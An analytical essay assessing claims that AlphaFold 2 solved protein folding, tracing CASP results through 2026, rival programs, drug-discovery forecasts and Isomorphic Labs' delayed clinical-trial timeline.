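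The organisers thought the network had generalised well beyond the structures in its training data, but not by learning the forces between atoms in the usual sense. Two of the hardest targets bind zinc, and another holds two haem groups, the iron-containing molecules that give blood its colour. AlphaFold 2 shaped the surrounding protein correctly even though its calculation included neither the zinc nor the haem. A simulation that left them out would have had no force holding the surrounding protein in place. The predictions are impressive, but they also support Chen and colleagues, because they suggest that the program had learned patterns that physics produces rather than the physics itself.

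Lupas and colleagues wrote that AlphaFold 2 had solved the basic problem for most proteins, provided the program has its databases and the protein is one that folds. They dismissed objections about understanding, or about the use of related sequences, saying that these "boil down to semantics". They're right that no experiment can decide whether "solved" should include an explanation. But the difference matters in practice, because a correct final structure doesn't show how quickly a protein folds or why it sometimes misfolds and causes disease. Lupas and colleagues seem to agree, since they also listed the folding path and the protein's responses to its surroundings as information in the sequence that AlphaFold 2 does not extract. They concluded that the program was the first step on a new path rather than the last step towards a solution.

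### What two specialists thought in December 2020

Within days of the conference, two researchers in the field had drawn most of these distinctions in blog posts. AlQuraishi (2020), in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, listed five tasks that people call protein folding: predicting a single domain, a whole protein, a complex, a protein's major alternative shapes, and the folding pathway. He thought AlphaFold 2 had solved the second task for ordinary single chains, with the help of related sequences. His standard was an error under 3 to 4 ångströms more than 90% of the time, which is much looser than the roughly 1.5 ångströms that correspond to a score of 90.

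AlQuraishi called this a solution because he distinguished scientific problems, where nobody knows whether a path to the answer exists, from engineering problems, where experts know roughly what to do, although it may take enormous effort. He argued that AlphaFold 2 had turned most of the remaining tasks, including complexes, into engineering. He was less sure about alternative shapes, and left the folding pathway "firmly in the realm of science".

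Carlos Outeiral, the doctoral student who wrote the Oxford Protein Informatics Group post, thought DeepMind had solved structure prediction, not protein folding as many press releases claimed. He considered the solution general but not universal. Some targets had been predicted poorly, and the Protein Data Bank, which supplied the training data, is biased towards proteins that crystallise easily. He thought there might also be problems where the alignment is small or uninformative, for example with antibodies.

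The two posts make testable predictions about the third premise, and by 2026 there was enough evidence to check them.

### Proteins with several shapes, or none

The first premise tacitly assumes that each sequence has one structure. Lane argues in *Protein structure prediction has reached the single-structure frontier* that this assumption limits AlphaFold 2 more than inaccuracy does. Proteins move, and many need to move to work.

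Lane's chief example is the main protease of the virus that causes Covid-19, an enzyme that cuts the virus's long protein chains into working pieces. By June 2022, laboratories had deposited 452 structures of it, made under different conditions and often with different molecules attached. AlphaFold 2's prediction was 1.2 ångströms from the nearest of them and 2.0 from the farthest. The two most different experimental structures were 1.75 ångströms apart, so in a few cases the prediction was closer to one experimental structure than another experimental structure was. Lane concludes that a prediction should count as experimentally accurate if it falls within the range of structures that experiments could produce.

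That is a reasonable standard, and more favorable to AlphaFold 2 than a comparison with one crystal structure. But the protease is an easy test, because the 2003 SARS virus has a nearly identical enzyme whose structure had been public for years before DeepMind trained the program.

Haemoglobin shows the limit better. It switches between a form that holds oxygen and one that doesn't, and AlphaFold 2's model lies about halfway between the two. Lane considers this a sensible prediction from a program that has no information about whether oxygen is present. But the model is of little use to a biologist who wants to know how haemoglobin picks up and releases oxygen, because that requires both forms.

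AlphaFold 2's confidence scores are sometimes lower for the parts of a protein that move. ABL, an enzyme that cancer drugs target, has a loop that moves between an active and an inactive position. Across 25 experimental structures, confidence tended to be lower where the structures varied more, with a correlation of 0.47. That correlation is too weak to identify moving parts reliably, especially because a shortage of related sequences also lowers the scores.

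A few proteins can change part of their fold, for instance by turning helices into sheets. According to work that Lane cites, AlphaFold 2 usually finds one fold of such a protein and misses the other, with only moderately reduced confidence. Another team got both folds for certain proteins by clustering the related sequences and running the program on each cluster separately. The alignment apparently contained the information for both folds, but the standard procedure produced only one. In 2026 CASP's organisers still described sets of alternative structures as a major area for expansion.

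Other proteins, or long stretches of them, have no stable shape until they bind to a partner. CASP14 could hardly test these, so Kryshtafovych and colleagues limited their claim to "single, ordered, proteins". They noticed that AlphaFold 2 sometimes gave several different structures for flexible regions, but they had too little experimental data to judge whether the variety was realistic. Researchers have since found that low confidence scores are a useful sign that a region has no fixed shape, though the scores don't show how the region moves.

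### Complexes, and CASP from 2022 to 2026

Most proteins work with partners, so complexes are a larger gap in the third premise. In CASP14, 39 groups tried to predict 22 complexes, and overall progress since 2018 was small. When there was no known template, the usual approach was docking, in which a program takes a finished model of each protein and looks for surfaces that match in shape and electric charge. Docking has trouble when the proteins change shape as they meet, as at least two of the CASP14 targets did, or wrap around each other, as three others did.

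In 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold-Multimer, which predicts several chains together instead of docking finished models. Predictions of complexes were much more accurate at CASP15 in 2022, which the organisers attribute mainly to AlphaFold 2 and methods built around it. The 2020 press release had called complexes the next frontier, and this fast progress fits AlQuraishi's view that they had become an engineering problem.

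Scientists now use these methods on a large scale. Han, Narain and colleagues applied AlphaFold-Multimer to the proteins of 2,812 viruses in *Systematic exploration of predicted quaternary structures within pandemic-relevant viral proteomes*. They predicted high-confidence structures for 5,279 pairs of different proteins and 2,749 pairs of identical ones. They then grouped similar contact surfaces into 1,598 types, 471 of which resembled nothing in the Protein Data Bank. They selected the pairs using the program's own confidence scores, so the new types still need to be confirmed in the laboratory.

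The results of CASP16, in 2024, were more mixed. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, by Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, judged fold prediction for single domains "nearly solved", since at least one group had the right overall fold for every target. Getting the fold right is easier than matching experimental accuracy, but this is good evidence that the success of 2020 was not due to a lucky set of targets. The remaining difficulties included irregular structures and shape changes caused by neighbouring chains. Such shape changes had also caused the problem with the flagellar protein.

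Beyond single proteins, the organisers saw a "performance plateau". During the contest DeepMind released AlphaFold 3, which also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules, and many groups incorporated it. Predictions of proteins bound to small molecules still often fell short of experimental accuracy. For DNA and RNA, deep learning was usually no better than older methods, "despite claims" that it had solved the problem. Both kinds of method failed badly when no related structure was available. Complexes of antibodies with the molecules they recognise were "a major failure area".

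Outeiral was right to worry about antibodies and small alignments. AlQuraishi's prediction is harder to judge, because he never said the engineering would be easy. Still, if experts had known roughly what to do, progress would probably have been steadier than a jump in 2022 followed by a plateau.

The organisers designed CASP17 around these weaknesses, with a separate category for immune complexes. The conference opened in Rome on 30 November 2026. That day, 毛 and 杨 (2026) reported in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had come first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system, EnsembleFold, collects extra evolutionary information, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects the best of their models. Coming first means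 the team did better than its rivals but doesn't show how close its models came to the measured structures, so it is unclear whether immune complexes are still a weakness.

### The later verdicts

*Science* made its strongest statements a year after Service's story. In December 2021 it named AI-powered structure prediction its Breakthrough of the Year, and its editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, wrote an accompanying editorial, "Proteins, proteins everywhere". Moore and colleagues were replying to Thorp, not Service, and took Thorp to be saying that the protein-folding problem had been solved. Chen and colleagues agreed with them about first principles but thought the award was deserved.

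The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences used the narrower name when it gave half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry to Jumper and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, "for protein structure prediction". The other half went to David Baker for designing new proteins by computer. His group had come second to AlphaFold 2 at CASP14.

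## Whether the promised benefits followed

The stories in *Science* also forecast that DeepMind would explain its method and that other groups would soon match it. They said drug designers would be able to work out the structure of every protein in a new virus, and that new medicines would arrive much sooner. The forecasts closest to structure prediction have been the most accurate.

### Disclosure of the method

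Service wrote that DeepMind, like every entrant, had agreed to reveal enough about its method for other groups to re-create it. He stated this as a fact about the contest's rules, without attributing it to anyone. DeepMind did disclose this, but late, and the rules could not have forced it to.

Disclosing methods at CASP was closer to a custom than to the condition of entry Service described. CASP expects speakers at its conference to describe their methods about as fully as a published paper would. According to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, who ran the contest, DeepMind's talk outlined four main changes since 2018 but was less detailed than that. They added that companies work under different constraints from universities, and that CASP cannot in practice insist on the release of all code and data.

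The delay caused controversy, and it lasted until July 2021, when DeepMind published a full description in *Nature* and released the code with it. It also opened a database of predicted structures, which later grew to more than 200 million. Sosnick (2023), in *AlphaFold developers Demis Hassabis and John Jumper share the 2023 Albert Lasker*, calls the release of the code very commendable and credits this openness with much of the program's rapid spread. (Sosnick co-advised Jumper's doctorate, so he is not a neutral judge, but the point about openness is hard to dispute.)

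The organisers doubted that the delay had done much harm. DeepMind took many months to publish full details after the 2018 contest and released no code, yet by 2020 other groups had clearly overtaken the first AlphaFold and free public servers had roughly matched it. This is a fair argument about researchers who build prediction programs, but it applies less to a biologist who wanted a structure in early 2021. DeepMind had not entered an automatic server in CASP14, so there was nowhere to send a sequence.

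### Whether other groups caught up within months

The organisers made a bold forecast, given AlphaFold 2's lead, that other groups would match DeepMind within "a matter of months". The assessors ranked entrants by adding up how far their models scored above the average for each target. AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 and the next group 90.8. Another group had a better model than AlphaFold 2 on only four targets. Sosnick cites an estimate by AlQuraishi that the program was five or six years ahead of existing methods.

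David Baker's group at the University of Washington, the runner-up at CASP14, published its program, RoseTTAFold, in *Science* on 15 July 2021, less than eight months after the conference and on the same day that DeepMind's paper appeared in *Nature*. In building it, Baek and colleagues had explored network designs related to what DeepMind outlined at the conference, so even an incomplete talk was useful to experts. The group also put the program on a public server.

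Sources differ on whether this counts as matching AlphaFold 2. Kryshtafovych and colleagues wrote that the Baker group had reported "similar" accuracy. Baek and colleagues themselves claimed only to be approaching it, which is the better description, since AlphaFold 2 was still ahead on the CASP14 targets. The forecast was right about the speed but somewhat too optimistic about the accuracy.

A closer match took longer and relied on DeepMind's publication. OpenFold, a project that AlQuraishi helped to lead, rewrote the program from the published description, trained it from scratch and released the result in 2022. On proteins from the 2022 contest, Ahdritz and colleagues (2024) found an average GDT_TS of about 74 for OpenFold and about 75 for AlphaFold 2, a negligible difference. These scores aren't comparable with the CASP14 median of 92.4 because the proteins were different. OpenFold shows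 that the July 2021 disclosure was detailed enough for others to rebuild the program, as Service had said DeepMind was obliged to make possible. It is little evidence of how soon anyone would have matched AlphaFold 2 without that disclosure.

The organisers also considered why a company had succeeded first, and pointed to DeepMind's unmatched expertise in deep learning and to a team larger than a typical academic group. They were less sure about the role of computing power. The other entrants together probably had far more people and computers than DeepMind, but they were split among many competing groups. The organisers blamed this division partly on how science is funded, especially in the United States. If they are right, it makes sense that the field caught up quickly, because it had the skill to use the ideas once it knew which ones worked.

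### The proteins of a new pathogen

Moult told Service that the method could let drug designers work out the structure of every protein in dangerous new pathogens like SARS-CoV-2. In the online version, which also circulated as *Artificial intelligence (AI) has solved one of biology's grand challenges*, they could do this "quickly", but the print version omits the word. This would require the predictions to be accurate for all of a pathogen's proteins, including unusual ones, and the designers would need a way to tell which predictions to trust.

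CASP14 happened to include a good test in target T1064, the SARS-CoV-2 protein ORF8. This protein varies so much that it shares only 30% of its sequence with its counterpart in the 2003 SARS virus. AlphaFold 2's first search found 19 related sequences, well under the 30 or so it usually needs. The program's confidence in its first prediction was low.

Jumper and colleagues describe what the team did next. They tried other sequence databases and kept the alignment that gave the highest confidence, which had 24 sequences. They also ran a version of the program with a newer database, reasoning that laboratories had probably sequenced more coronaviruses in the preceding months. Because the protein might have had more than one plausible shape, they then built an experimental version of the network for it. This version ran four copies of AlphaFold 2 with identical settings except for one learned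 label each, which allowed the copies to give different answers. During training, the error to be reduced was

L = 0.95 L<sub>best</sub> + 0.016 (L<sub>2</sub> + L<sub>3</sub> + L<sub>4</sub>)

where L<sub>best</sub> is the error of whichever copy did best on that protein. Nearly all the correction therefore went to the best copy, and the other three could try different shapes at little cost.

The new version was more confident, but training of this kind can make a network overconfident. The team checked it on five other viral proteins with few known relatives and found that higher confidence still went with higher accuracy. Five more runs gave 20 more predictions, and the team put the two most confident first. They also knew from earlier research that ORF8 probably contained nine beta strands, and the confident models had more of this structure.

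The prediction scored 87, which is just below the organisers' threshold for matching experiment but excellent for a protein with so few relatives. In the region that the organisers illustrated, even the side chains agreed closely with the crystal structure. The first-choice model scored 11.8 points above the average of the team's five submissions, so choosing well mattered a great deal.

ORF8 is more mixed evidence for Moult's forecast. DeepMind usually had a prediction within a day, with one researcher at a time running the system. But the result required the program's own developers, a custom network and a good deal of judgment, none of which a drug designer would have had in 2020. Jumper and colleagues report that by the end of the contest their automatic system did as well on average as it had with manual help. But they attribute most of that gain to training on longer stretches of protein,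 which fixed a problem with very long chains and would not obviously help a short protein like ORF8. Meanwhile, a laboratory had solved ORF8's crystal structure at a resolution of 2.0 ångströms without waiting for a prediction.

In a larger exercise earlier in the pandemic, the difficulty was telling which models were best. The CASP community worked together to model ten SARS-CoV-2 proteins that had no experimental structure and no useful template. Many groups sent in models, and others estimated which were most accurate. According to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, these estimates hardly agreed. When laboratories later solved the structures of two of these proteins, DeepMind's models were by far the most accurate, but only one estimation method had ranked a DeepMind model first, and only for one protein.

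So the best models of those two proteins were available during the emergency, and nearly everyone overlooked them. Part of the reason is probably that many of the methods rate models by how well they agree with one another, and DeepMind's were so much better than the rest that they matched none of them. AlphaFold 2's own confidence scores are a better guide. In CASP14, its error estimates scored 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

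By 2026 the forecast was largely true for single proteins. Anyone can now run the program on a new virus's sequences, and Han and colleagues' survey of 2,812 viruses shows that this can be done on a large scale. "Every protein" is still too strong, because fast-evolving viral proteins often have few known relatives, and predictions for such proteins remain less reliable. Moult also called structures "a key step in the hunt for molecules" to block the virus, but the ability to predict structures doesn't establish how important they are to that hunt.

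### Effects on research

Thornton told Service that the achievement would "change the future of structural biology and protein research". This prediction is so vague that almost any outcome would fit it, but it would be false if biologists had kept working as before.

The promised benefits did not follow, although AlphaFold came into wide use. Sosnick wrote in 2023 that he heard the phrase "I alphafolded it" almost every day, and that researchers now expected to find a usable predicted structure for whatever protein they studied. By December 2025, more than 3.3 million researchers in over 190 countries had used AlphaFold.

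The benefits of AlphaFold 2 are harder to measure than its use. The Innovation Growth Lab, a group that studies how to support innovation, estimated that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures, a result that DeepMind publicised in 2025. An increase is plausible, given how much the predictions help with x-ray data, and it runs against the idea that prediction would put experimenters out of work. But researchers who adopt a new tool early may well have been more productive already, so the program may not account for all of the 40%.

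Service also mentioned the hope for enzymes that make biofuels or break down waste plastic. Designing such enzymes is the reverse of AlphaFold 2's task, because designers start from a desired shape and look for a sequence that will fold into it. AlphaFold 2 was not built for this, but designers can use it to check whether a proposed sequence is likely to fold as intended, or to search for sequences whose predicted shape fits the design.

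### New medicines

The most ambitious forecast was in Service's first paragraph, where he reported that the organisers expected the method to dramatically speed up the creation of new medicines. The fair test is whether drugs reach patients much sooner or many more of them succeed.

Fortune (2026) gives the usual figures for developing a drug: more than a decade, more than $2 billion, and a 90% failure rate in clinical trials. It also credits AlphaFold 2 with cutting research that took years to minutes. Both can be true, because the reduction to minutes applies to one step near the beginning of drug development.

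Derek Lowe, a chemist who has spent his career in drug discovery, was impressed by AlphaFold but thought the headlines about it revolutionising drug discovery were overblown. In *Protein structure prediction is a hard problem, but even harder ones remain*, published in Chemistry World in 2021, he wrote that it is "very, very rare" for the lack of a protein structure to hold up a project. Chemists test compounds on the purified protein or on living cells to learn whether they work and whether the newer ones are better. A structure may or may not suggest what to make next. Later tests show how the body absorbs and breaks down the compound and whether it is poisonous, and a protein's structure is of little help in predicting any of these.

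Drugs are then tested in people, and Lowe put the failure rate at this stage at 85%. In his account, drugs fail because researchers chose the wrong protein to target or because the drug does something nobody anticipated. Knowing the target's shape doesn't prevent either problem.

Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop and a predicted structure saves one of them. That is a useful saving, but only about 8% of the total. If 90% of drugs fail in trials, a company must test ten, on average, for each one that succeeds. Cutting the failure rate to 80% would halve that number to five, which would increase the supply of medicines far more than saving a year at the start.

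Lowe's argument leaves out the projects that companies never start, though. Companies may avoid some proteins because they know too little about them to begin. If predicted structures make some of those proteins worth attempting, the benefit would be new projects, and Lowe considered only what slows down existing ones.

He also raised a technical objection, which researchers have since tested. Proteins change shape when a small molecule binds to them, sometimes a great deal, and AlphaFold 2 could not predict these changes. A predicted pocket might therefore have the wrong shape for finding drugs. Computer searches for drugs usually rely on docking, in which a program fits each candidate molecule into the pocket in many positions and scores the fit.

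Wong and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking AlphaFold-enabled molecular docking predictions for antibiotic discovery*, docked 218 antibacterial compounds to predicted structures of 296 proteins that the bacterium *E. coli* needs to live. For 12 of the proteins, they also measured in the laboratory which compounds were inhibitors. They scored the method by the chance that it ranks a true inhibitor above an inactive compound, so guessing would score 0.5. Docking scored 0.48, and rescoring the results with machine learning raised this to 0.63 at best. Docking to experimental structures of the same proteins did about as badly, which indicates that the docking method caused most of the errors.

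Lyu and colleagues (2024) got a much better result in *AlphaFold2 structures guide prospective ligand discovery*. They docked very large libraries of molecules to two human receptors, sigma-2 and the serotonin receptor 5-HT2A, using AlphaFold 2's models in one set of searches and experimental structures in the other. They then made and tested hundreds of the top-scoring molecules. Roughly half of those tested against sigma-2 bound to it, as did roughly a quarter of those tested against 5-HT2A. These rates differed little between predicted and experimental structures, even though the predicted pockets differed in detail from the measured ones.

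Wong and colleagues tried to identify which of many proteins a given compound acts on, which is harder than the other study's task of finding a molecule that binds to one chosen pocket. For that narrower task, AlphaFold 2's models can evidently replace an experimental structure, at least for some receptors, so Lowe's worry about pockets now looks too pessimistic as a general rule. His main argument still stands, because finding a molecule that binds is only the start of a drug project.

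The company best placed to prove him wrong is Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis founded in 2021 as an offshoot of DeepMind to design drugs with AI. In January 2025 Hassabis told an audience at the World Economic Forum in Davos that he hoped some of the company's drugs would be "in clinical trials by the end of the year" and that this was the plan, according to Gulf News' *DeepMind expects clinical trials for AI-designed drugs this year* (2025). No trial had begun by the end of that year. In Davos in January 2026, he gave the end of 2026 as the new date, as Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026) reported.

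In May 2026 Hassabis said he "misspoke" in 2025 and had meant preclinical trials, which the company had since begun, according to Quartz (2026). Preclinical trials test a drug in cells and animals before any person takes it. His explanation is hard to reconcile with his original words, which were specific. He would not name the drug or the disease.

Dina (2026), in *Isomorphic Labs valuation could hit $50bn in a $5bn funding round*, reported that the company's drugs were still preclinical on 5 November 2026. Twelve days later Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that it had raised the $5 billion. The announcement mentions positive preclinical results in cancer and immunology but gives no data, and it describes clinical trials as still to come. Investors have put $7.7 billion into the company since spring 2025, which shows how much they expect of it.

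Six years after Service's story, the company that grew most directly out of AlphaFold had not announced a medicine or the start of a trial in people. The record so far doesn't show that AI cannot speed up drug development. Drug companies commonly miss deadlines by a year, and one founded in 2021 would not normally have a drug on the market by now.

If one of Isomorphic Labs' drugs succeeds, AlphaFold 2 will deserve only part of the credit. The company now relies on its own newer system, which is proprietary, unlike AlphaFold 2, which was released openly in 2021. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs said the new system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of how small molecules bind to proteins. It also said the system's new capabilities help to "bridge the gap between structure prediction and real-world drug discovery", a gap Service's opening paragraph did not mention.
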